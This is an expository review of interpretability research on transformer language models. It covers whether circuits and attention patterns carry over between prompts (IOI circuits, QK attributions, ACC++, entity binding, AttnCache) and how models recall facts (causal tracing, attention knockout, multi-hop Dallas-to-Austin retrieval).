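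Changing a template usually moves words to new positions, but ACDC, as used here, keeps or removes a connection at every position at once. If a model used the same connection at "Mary" in one template and at "John" in another, the circuit would keep it at both. The circuit could then transfer well between the templates even though the model uses the connection differently in each. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their own task, where the fixed layout keeps its effect small.

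Their procedure could still be applied to templates. One would find several circuits on fresh samples from each template, keep the connections that most templates share, and then add those specific to one template. If the additions improved performance on all templates about equally, they would probably be interchangeable parts of one mechanism. If they improved it only on their own template, or reduced it on the others, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger.

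## Whether similar prompts share attention patterns

Two circuits can contain the same head even though it attends to different tokens in each and so copies different things. The claim that similar prompts share attention patterns can therefore mean three things, each stronger than the one before:

- The same heads matter for the answer on both prompts.
- These heads attend to tokens in the same roles, such as the indirect object, even if those tokens are at different positions.
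- The heads attend to those tokens for the same reason, meaning that the same signals from earlier components direct them there.

Most of the evidence for circuit reuse is about which heads matter. A little of it is about the roles those heads play, such as Nainani and colleagues' finding that attention was stable in most heads of the isolated IOI circuit. None of it explains why the heads attend where they do.

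### One pattern with two causes

Two prompts can have identical attention patterns for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at the last token divides its attention among four earlier tokens. The right name has an attention score of 4, and the other three tokens have scores of 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the right name gets 54.6 / 57.6, or about 0.95, of the head's attention. Prompts A and B both produce these scores, but the right name's score of 4 comes from different signals in each prompt.

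| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Points from the signal "second of two names" | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the signal "name not repeated" | 0 | 3 |
| Points from other signals | 1 | 1 |
| Attention to the right name | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same, without "second of two names" | 0.48 | 0.95 |

Removing the first signal leaves the right name in prompt A with a score of 1 and a weight of 2.7 / 5.7, or 0.48, but has no effect on prompt B. A researcher who compared only the attention patterns would see no difference between the prompts, even though an edit that suppressed this signal would harm only prompt A. The two signals would also generalise differently, because "second of two names" would select the wrong name if the right one came first.

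Softmax also hides smaller differences. Losing a signal that adds 1 point to the attention score would lower the attention weight only from 0.95 to 0.87, so a head can depend on a somewhat different mix of signals from prompt to prompt while its pattern hardly changes.

### Attention scores as sums of feature pairs

Explaining why a head attends to a token requires dividing its attention score into contributions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, where they work. They divided the score into contributions from features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". They find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each vector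 as a sum of a few such directions.

Queries and keys are linear functions of the vectors at their positions, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ a(i) · b(j) · w(i, j) + remaining terms

Here a(i) is the activation of feature i at the position that attends, b(j) is the activation of feature j at the position attended to, and w(i, j) is the weight the head's combined query-key matrix gives to that pair. The remaining terms cover biases and the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Kamath and colleagues call the terms of this sum QK attributions and sort them by size.

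Their earlier method drew attribution graphs, which trace an answer back through the features that led to it. It froze the attention patterns, treating the weights from the actual run as constants, because this makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The graphs could therefore show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. In the invented example, the frozen weight would be 0.95 on both prompts, so it wouldn't reveal the difference between them. The graphs also summed the contributions of all heads, so they didn't show which head had carried the information. Kamath and colleagues concede that the omission made the graphs useless for many prompts.

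The graph now also includes head loadings, which give the share of each edge that each head is responsible for. The number of routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so features are placed at every layer and each edge crosses only one layer of attention. The head loadings show which heads to examine, and the QK attributions then show what drives those heads.

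One test prompt mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The old graph showed only that the "Sally" token had a strong direct effect on the answer. The new analysis found two contributions to the heads' attention scores, one that favours any name and one that favours names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in the heads with high loadings, about 3–10% of all heads, changing only the computation of the attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. The researchers had to change that many heads because when some stopped attending to "Sally", others compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

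In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the prompt ends after the second "Aunt Mary", and the model adds "Sue". Two feature pairs direct attention to "Sue". The first pairs a "Mary" feature at the attending position with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". The second pairs the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at one position with the same feature at the other. Cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. A reworded prompt could therefore remove one pair and keep the other, and the attention pattern might look much the same.

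Another prompt, written in French, calls for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model outputs "grand" (big). A limited set of attention heads mediates the change from small to large. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features at the attending position, the model became much less likely to output "grand" and began to produce words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible" (weak). Inhibiting the "adjective" features at the attended position had a similar but weaker effect.

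The third case is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that select the answer match a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question with a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. These heads also have a bias towards correct answers in any context. To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to option A or option C, and they report that the results confirmed the mechanism. They couldn't establish how the model computes the "correct answer" feature, because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

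Changing a single word in a prompt can also change which heads carry the information that decides the answer, even when the rest of the prompt stays the same. Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model says "Yes", and asked whether it is red, it says "No". Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and a different set does so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads flipped the answer to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question.

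These are case studies of a few prompts in one model. The method also explains individual scores, but the attention pattern depends on how each score compares with the scores of all the other tokens. A contribution that added 2 points to every token's score would top the list of attributions without changing any attention weight. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other tokens by hand, but they have no automatic way to identify which ones matter.

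### Heads with several roles

Finding the same head in two circuits is weaker evidence if heads routinely do unrelated jobs. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a tool for examining one head over a broad sample of text instead of a single task, and apply it to the same model. They found an early head with three separate behaviours:

- In years from 1000 to 1999, which the model reads as two tokens, it attends from the last three digits to the initial "1".
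- In long words split into several tokens, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- At a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which helps the model keep track of line width.

The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. A circuit for completing years and a circuit for breaking lines could share this head and nothing else. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit on the year behaviour that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown.

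The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions is harder to classify. It also acts in dialogues between two speakers and in code that classifies sentiment. In each setting it copies whatever is stored at the token it attends to, but a different set of features directs it there. The query feature for multiple-choice questions, for example, never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment. Judged by these features, the head attends for many different reasons. However, its key matrix maps features that are nearly unrelated in the residual stream close together, so they all tell the head roughly "this is the relevant content". Luger and colleagues lean towards calling this one behaviour but are not fully convinced. Whether two prompts share a reason for attention can therefore depend on whether one compares the features in the residual stream or only the part of them that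 the head reads.

Labelling tokens by role has a similar problem, because a token's role in the sentence may have little to do with why a head attends to it. One head in the study tends to connect places that don't belong together. In sentences that list five cities and assign them all to one country, the country attends more to the single foreign city than to any of its own in 98% of 185 cases. But in a passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a" that a role-based scheme would label as filler. The label would miss the connection, which is that an earlier head had written features for Zambia into the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

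Individual heads may be the wrong unit for comparing attention across prompts. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each of its learned features moves one kind of information and can use a mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. If one behaviour is spread over several heads, two prompts can share it while relying on those heads to different degrees. A list of important heads would then understate what the prompts have in common.

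### Tracing the signals on a single prompt

Franco and colleagues address the competition between tokens directly. Their method, ACC++, finds the signals that make a head attend to a given token. It works on one prompt at a time and doesn't require an autoencoder or a counterfactual prompt.

It starts from the head's combined query-key matrix, Ω. The score for attending from token d to token s is x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s), where x(d) and x(s) are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts, turns this into a sum over pairs of directions:

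score = Σ σ(k) · (x(d) · u(k)) · (v(k) · x(s)), for k = 1 to R

Each direction u(k) at the attending token is paired with one direction v(k) at the attended token, and σ(k) is the pair's strength. In GPT-2 small, R is 64, so each head has 64 of these pairs through which earlier components can influence its attention. The search has four steps.

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens where the head's attention weight is high.
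2. Split the vector at the attending token into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each of the directions u(k). Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention weight, using integrated gradients. Then remove the candidates in order, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

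A corresponding search finds signals on the attended side. It removes a component's output along v(k) from all the tokens that could receive attention, not just from the one that receives the most.

The threshold is usually 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, which is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if attention were uniform. At the fourteenth token of the ABBA prompt, the threshold would be 0.18. Here is the search on a case like the one at the start of this section, with four tokens to choose from and a threshold of 2.5 / 4, or 0.625.

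| Candidate | Points to the right name | Points to each rival | Estimated effect on weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The right name scores 6 and each rival scores 2, so the right name's weight is again 0.95. Candidate 3 contributes more points than candidate 2, but it raises every token's score equally, so it doesn't change the weight. Removing candidate 1 lowers the weight to 0.48, which is below the threshold, so the search stops with one signal.

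To trace a whole circuit, Franco and colleagues begin with the components that directly affect the right answer's logit, find the signals behind their attention, and repeat the search on the heads that sent those signals. Most of these signals use a single direction. An earlier version of the method approximated the effect on attention with a linear formula and kept many unnecessary components. On IOI, the new version reduces the average trace from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B.

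The researchers also used one language model to label each signal based on the texts where it was strongest, and another to judge whether the label fitted those texts better than random texts. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful label, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

### Prompt families in IOI

Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each IOI prompt that the model answered correctly, across both name orders and fifteen wordings. They treated a circuit as a set of connections, each labelled with the direction it uses, and grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance. This comparison is finer than ordinary edge overlap, because a connection counts as shared only if both circuits use the same direction for it.

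In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by whether they came from ABBA or BABA prompts, with no visible grouping by wording within either set. In Pythia-160M, they form many smaller groups that follow the wording. A change to the prompt that barely affects the circuit in one model may therefore affect it a lot in another. The split in GPT-2 small agrees with the transfer test by Rai and colleagues, in which the circuit from ABBA prompts did much worse on BABA prompts than the BABA circuit did.

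To see what separates the two halves, Franco and colleagues picked the most typical circuit from each and compared the signals arriving at every head. Many were similar, but the signals arriving at head 9.9, a Name Mover Head, differed clearly at the final token, where their cosine similarity between the two circuits was negative.

In the typical BABA prompt, Jack and Kelly go to a garden, where Jack gives a basketball to someone. Four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" that is labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6, one of the S-Inhibition Heads, writes the matching signal at the final "to", and the match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". In the typical ABBA prompt, the right name comes first, so this signal can't identify it. The signals in that prompt have vaguer labels, about words that complete or mirror a parallel structure. As in the invented example, head 9.9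 therefore does the same job on both prompts and attends to the same role, but different signals cause it to do so.

A single mechanism that takes two values could explain part of this result more simply. Wang and colleagues had already found that the S-Inhibition Heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name. If one direction encodes that position, with one sign for "first" and the opposite sign for "second", the signals for the two name orders would have a negative cosine similarity, as they do here. The grouping of circuits is evidence against this as the full explanation, because it ignores signs and still separates the two orders. The typical prompts also differ in more than name order, since one has a single sentence and the other has two. Testing the same wording in both orders would be a cleaner comparison for head 9.9.

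The results for translated prompts are similar. The four languages share components more than signals. But in mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits group first by name order and then by language, so an English ABBA prompt has more in common with a French ABBA prompt than with an English BABA prompt. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mix more than the others. The distance between two languages' circuits also rises with their grammatical distance (a correlation of 0.83) and with their distance in the family tree of languages (0.88), though these correlations are based on only six language pairs.

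The threshold comes from a rule of thumb, and Franco and colleagues used a lower threshold for the multilingual prompts, which produces larger circuits. The traces stop at MLP layers, so they can show that an MLP layer sent a signal but not what caused it. Because tracing uses no counterfactual prompt, a trace can also include signals that are the same on every prompt, such as a general tendency to attend to names. These signals would make circuits look more alike, so they can't explain the split between the groups. The labels come from language models, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

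A signal also has to affect the model's answer, not just its attention. Removing subsets of the signals that ACC++ had found changed IOI performance substantially, while removing random signals had a much weaker effect. But the paper does not report a transfer test between the groups, so it's unclear how much of the model's preference for the right name depends on the signals that differ.

### Retrieving one item from a list

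In entity binding, the reason a model attends to a token can change even when the prompt's template and wording stay fixed. A prompt might list who loves what, then ask what one of the people loves. Earlier work had concluded that models look up the answer by its position in the list, but *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) shows that in longer lists they combine this positional mechanism with two others. The positional mechanism retrieves whatever is in, say, the second group. The lexical mechanism retrieves whatever belongs with the name in the question, and the reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

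On an ordinary prompt all three give the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of prompts on which they disagree.

| Group | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They took the vector at the last token of the counterfactual prompt, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. If the vector encodes a position, the model should retrieve the answer from group 2, which is "jam". If it encodes the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", and if it encodes a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

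In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determines the answer almost alone at the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounts for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the rest are items from neighbouring groups, as if position were represented only roughly. The other two mechanisms have more influence there. The lexical mechanism dominates when the answer is the last item in its group, and the reflexive one when it is the first. Attention runs only backwards, so in *Tim loves tea*, information about "tea" can't reach the position of "Tim", and the model has to retrieve the name another way when asked who loves tea.

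The reflexive mechanism is the least intuitive, and the vector might already have contained the word "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this with counterfactual prompts whose answer, "cod", didn't occur in the original prompt. Inserting the vector didn't make the model output "cod", which is consistent with the vector holding a pointer to a word that wasn't there. Inserting the vector from the next layer did, because by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

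They then predicted the model's choices with a simple formula. The score of the item in group i is

Y(i) = w(P) · N(i; p, s) + w(L) · [i = l] + w(R) · [i = r]

where p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve around p with a width s that depends on the position, and each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights are learned from the model's behaviour, and those for the lexical and reflexive terms also vary with the group. In Gemma-2 2B, the predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with only an exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for guessing all items equally. Keeping all three mechanisms but making the position exact gave 0.85.

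The pattern of results was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It also held when the researchers loosened the template by putting filler sentences between the groups. Little changed at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened and the positional information had nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

So the model can attend to the requested item in two prompts with the same wording, but through a different mix of mechanisms depending on that item's position in the list. This could be why circuits for different positions failed to transfer in Rai and colleagues' tests. But if the positional mechanism dominates at both ends of the list, the circuits for the first and last objects should resemble each other, and in Qwen2.5-7B those two overlapped least. This may be because Rai and colleagues used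 lists of eight objects instead of 20, or because the same mechanism needs different connections to mark the start and the end of a list.

### Reusing one input's attention on another

Engineers care about shared attention patterns because calculating them takes a lot of compute for long inputs. *AttnCache* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2025) stores the patterns of many inputs and reuses them. For a new input, a small network predicts which stored input has the most similar patterns. If the match is close enough, the model uses that input's patterns in every layer and head, without computing queries or keys. The values, which determine what the heads copy, still come from the new input.

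Earlier methods of this kind, such as SAN and LazyFormer, reuse attention patterns from one layer in later layers for the same input. The table compares the methods on seven tests of how well a model's sentence representations reflect human judgements of similarity. The scores are rank correlations multiplied by 100.

| Model | Full model | AttnCache | AttnCache, matched layer by layer | SAN | LazyFormer |
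|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6 | 67.8 | 50.4 | 30.3 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.9 | 69.6 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1 | 70.3 | 50.6 | 46.4 | 45.7 |

AttnCache loses only one to two points, but this does not show that sentences with different meanings can exchange attention patterns almost freely. The system reuses a pattern only when it predicts a near-perfect match, and otherwise runs the model as usual. In a test on 100 sentences, it found a match for 30% of them. The share was probably higher in the main tests, since the reported speed of Llama-3-8B implies reuse on roughly 70% of inputs. Either way, the average loss includes inputs on which nothing changed, and reuse was limited to the inputs whose patterns were already most alike.

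Looser matching lowers accuracy more. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, the accuracy of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, fell from 91.3% to 90.2% at the usual similarity threshold of 0.99 and to 85.7% at 0.95. The version that searches for a match in each layer separately does much worse in the table above, but it also ignores input length, so it is unclear which change is responsible.

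The shared form of the inputs probably also makes their attention patterns more similar. Song and colleagues illustrate their idea with two sentences that differ in meaning but appear inside the same instruction, which asks the model to express the sentence in one word. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, and most of the words outside the quotation marks are identical, so some of the similarity in attention may come from the template. The system matches patterns by position and doesn't check whether the tokens at a position have the same role.

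The tasks also tolerate errors in attention. A representation of a whole sentence can stay accurate despite much misdirected attention, whereas in IOI, moving the attention of a few heads from one name to the other would reverse the answer. Multiple-choice mathematics questions are closer to IOI in this respect. With five solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3-3B scored 47.0% on them with AttnCache and 47.8% without it. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/115, so the test probably had 115 questions, and the gap is one question. Across six versions of the prompt, AttnCache got between three fewer and one more question right than the full model. The full model scored only 29% to 48%, and guessing would give 25%, so reused attention could not lower the scores much.

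### Imposing one prompt's pattern on another

A direct test of whether two prompts share attention patterns would match their tokens by role, then impose prompt A's pattern on prompt B. AttnCache comes close to this but doesn't match tokens by role. The test could be run on IOI prompts.

1. Label the tokens of both prompts by role: indirect object, first and second mention of the subject, final token, and so on.
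2. Run the model on A and record how much attention each head gives from each role to every other.
3. Run the model on B, but replace the heads' attention weights with those from A, role by role. Values still come from B. Weight that A gave to tokens without a counterpart goes to B's unmatched tokens, so that the weights still sum to 1.
4. Compare the logit difference with the one B has under its own pattern, and with the one it has under a pattern from an unrelated task.

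When an attention pattern from one prompt is imposed on another, tokens need to be matched by role rather than position. In the ABBA prompt, the Name Mover Heads put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary", at token 2. Matching by position would put that weight on "John" in the BABA prompt and favour the wrong answer. Matching by role puts it on token 4, which is "Mary" in that prompt.

The result could be scored on the same scale as faithfulness. Suppose B has a logit difference of 3.5 under its own pattern, −0.5 under the unrelated one and 3.1 under A's. The score is then (3.1 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.9, so the two patterns are nearly interchangeable for this task. A low score would be harder to interpret, because a small error in an early layer affects everything after it. Replacing the pattern of one head at a time, with the others frozen, would show where the prompts differ. Freezing also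 prevents the compensation that Kamath and colleagues saw when they made some heads stop attending.

In a related experiment, Merullo and colleagues raised accuracy on Colored Objects by forcing four heads to attend to the wrong colours, though they chose the pattern by hand instead of taking it from another prompt. Their result shows that attention patterns alone can determine whether a model gets a task right, which must be true for the test to be informative.

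A high score would show that the heads can use the same pattern on both prompts, but not that the same signals produce it, because the test overrides the query-key computation. Comparing the causes requires intervening earlier, either by removing a signal found on A and checking whether B's attention also falls, or by moving the vector that forms the query from one prompt to the other, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did.

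Based on Franco and colleagues' findings, the two kinds of test should give different results in GPT-2 small. Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to in both name orders, so exchanging its attention patterns by role should do little harm. Removing the signal for the second item in a pair should lower the head's attention to the right name on BABA prompts but have little effect on ABBA prompts.

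## Tasks in which MLP layers retrieve stored knowledge

In IOI, the answer is in the prompt, and the heads only have to find it and copy it. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the answer "German" isn't in the prompt, so the model has to produce it from what it learned in training. Attention heads still have to move information about Merkel from an earlier position to the last token. But if MLP layers supply the knowledge, two such prompts could have the same attention patterns and different answers.

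For these tasks, whether a circuit carries over depends on which tokens the attention heads read from (routing) and what the MLP layers write at those tokens (content).

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. Causal tracing resembles activation patching, but it corrupts the prompt with noise instead of replacing it with a counterfactual prompt. The probabilities in this example are invented.

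1. Run the model on the Merkel prompt and store the output of every component. The probability of "German" is 0.80.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Angela Merkel". The probability falls to 0.10.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the stored output of one component at one position. The probability rises to 0.45.

The component's indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10, or 0.35. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, divide this by the total drop so that they can compare models:

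effect = 100 × (P(restored) − P(noisy)) / (P(clean) − P(noisy))

Here that gives 50%. One MLP or attention layer contributes little by itself, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Meng and colleagues found that the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. When they restored only MLP outputs at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They found a second site in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where attention mattered more. A site there is unsurprising because the model reads out its answer at that point.

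A large effect shows that a component's output is enough to recover much of the answer, but the component need not store the fact. A component that passes the subject's identity to later layers would also have a large effect.

### Attention knockout and the three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the information moves. Their attention knockout sets the attention weights from one position to another to zero in a few neighbouring layers. If the right answer then becomes less likely, the model needed that connection at that depth. A blog post on the paper, *Literature Review*, summarises the resulting account in three steps:

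1. Early MLP layers enrich the subject. At "Merkel", they add attributes such as her nationality, language and profession.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, here "mother tongue", to the last token.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers read from the enriched subject and extract the attribute that the prompt calls for.

Important information from the relation's words reaches the prompt's last token before information from the subject does. Enrichment also depends on attention, because early heads must first gather information from the subject's tokens at the subject's last position.

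### Additive recall

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that the model's extraction step adds up several partial answers to reach one, rather than retrieving it in a single lookup. In one of their examples, the model must name the country the Colosseum is in. Some heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. Others attend to the relation and promote countries in general, and some do both. MLP layers also promote words that fit the relation.

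| Contribution to the logit of | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Heads that read the relation | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| MLP layers at the last token | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | +4 | +2 | +2 |

No single row is enough to select Italy. The model outputs it only because it fits both the subject and the relation. If the question were about the Colosseum's city instead, the first row could stay the same, but the other two would have to change. A circuit for one relation may therefore share its subject heads with a circuit for another without being able to answer both questions.

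### Several layers and several routes

Later work complicated this account of the enrichment step. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it had completed correctly.

Hochman and colleagues' method first finds the earliest layer after which the subject needs no more processing, by copying the subject's vector from one layer into all later layers and checking whether the answer stays the same. It then works forwards from the embedding, skipping as many layers as possible at each step. The skipped layers carry activations from a counterfactual subject of the same type and length, such as Bill Gates for Angela Merkel. The remaining layers form a path. To find an alternative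 path, the researchers ran the search again and let it continue into later layers.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average number of layers in the main path | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

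The fact usually becomes available early, as in the three-step account, but no single layer retrieves it. For about a third of the prompts, combining the early part of one path with the later part of the other also works. So two circuits for the same fact could contain different layers even though the model has the same knowledge available in both. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses the alternative paths in ordinary runs. The paths' end points also depend on the search. When the skipped layers carried no counterfactual information, the average end point in Llama moved from layer 13.9 to 17.7.

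The model also often needs to read from the subject's representation before that representation is complete. When the researchers gave later layers the finished representation but made everything before it counterfactual, Llama answered incorrectly in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. In about half of Llama's main paths, at least one layer on the path must pass information directly to later tokens.

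Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is misleading. Their experiments support this only for whole layers, because each layer they keep or skip contains both attention and an MLP. The results don't show how much each of the two contributes.

### Differences between model families

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, early MLP layers had large effects at the subject's last token, as expected. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers did too.

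To test how much the restoration relied on each kind of layer, they then restored a hidden state as before but held the most influential attention or MLP layers at their noisy values. The table shows how much this reduced the average effect.

| Model | Attention held | MLP held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

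By this test, MLP layers matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked. In a third test, they therefore zeroed the attention or MLP updates at the subject's last token in five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were plausible words for the subject. Zeroing early attention updates lowered this count substantially in the Qwen-based models, so they conclude that these models store many facts in attention.

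The results of the three tests would also be consistent with each other if early attention in Qwen mainly assembled the subject's name. Restoring its output would then give the MLP layers the subject's identity, and blocking it would leave them with only part of the name. The facts could still come from the MLP layers, which would explain why holding those layers at their noisy values does so much damage. Repeating the tests on subjects with single-token names would be a simple check. Choe and colleagues name subject tokenization as one possible cause of the difference but haven't settled the question.

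The difference doesn't exactly follow model families either. Llama-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the third test, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Park and Jo traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found its main early site in the MLP layers, with a smaller contribution from attention.

Park and Jo also traced two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. Although these models can use words on both sides of the subject, they had the same early MLP site at the subject's last token. Its effect was weaker and more spread out than in the comparable next-word models, even for facts on which the models were equally confident. The rough location of recall therefore seems more stable across kinds of models than the individual components.

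### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Completing the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that predicts MLP outputs from a small number of active features, and manually grouped features with related meanings.

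The resulting attribution graph has two main branches. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin". In the other, "capital" features activate "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". The model combines the two branches to answer, though it also uses a shortcut that bypasses the two-step reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited each group in the original model. When they inhibited "Dallas", the "Texas" features became less active and the model named other state capitals, while "say a capital" hardly changed. When they inhibited "capital", the "say a capital" features became less active but "Texas" changed little. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. So the prompt's two pieces of information are at least partly separable.

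For the strongest test, they traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The graph had the same form, with "California" features where "Texas" had been. They then inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The rest of the computation evidently accepts a different US state as input. Swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention.

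These examples were selected from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues get a satisfying graph for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and each graph covers only a fraction of the computation. The graphs also keep attention patterns fixed, so they can't show why the heads attend to "Dallas".

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar structure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without a transcoder. On the Dallas question, 257 of the model's MLP neurons had high attribution scores. They picked 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into six groups much like those in Claude. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. The "state" group was the only one whose suppression never changed the top answer.

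They also built a set of 50 such questions and changed the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron. In most of them, this switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". One MLP neuron can therefore have the same effect for many subjects, though the neurons for Texas should have little effect on a question about Oakland.

### Changing the subject, the relation or the wording

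If only the subject of a prompt changes, the routing and the features for the relation should stay the same, while the features for the subject should be replaced. The Dallas and Oakland prompts fit this expectation, as does the "say a capital" neuron. But neither study compared attention patterns across its prompts, so the evidence for stable routing is indirect.

A new subject can also change how the model gets its answer. In an example from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows the author's birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish. The study distinguishes exact recall, heuristics like this one, guesswork and general language modelling, and finds that causal tracing gives different results for each. A dataset with one template and only correct answers may still mix several of these cases.

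If only the relation changes, the model can retrieve the same attributes of the subject and select a different one. The experiment in which "Texas" features stayed active when "capital" was inhibited supports this. But word order matters, because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first, so the MLP layers at "Merkel" can already use it to retrieve her language over other attributes. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", those layers have no information about the relation. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier findings that, in this order, retrieval can also happen at the relation and at the last token.

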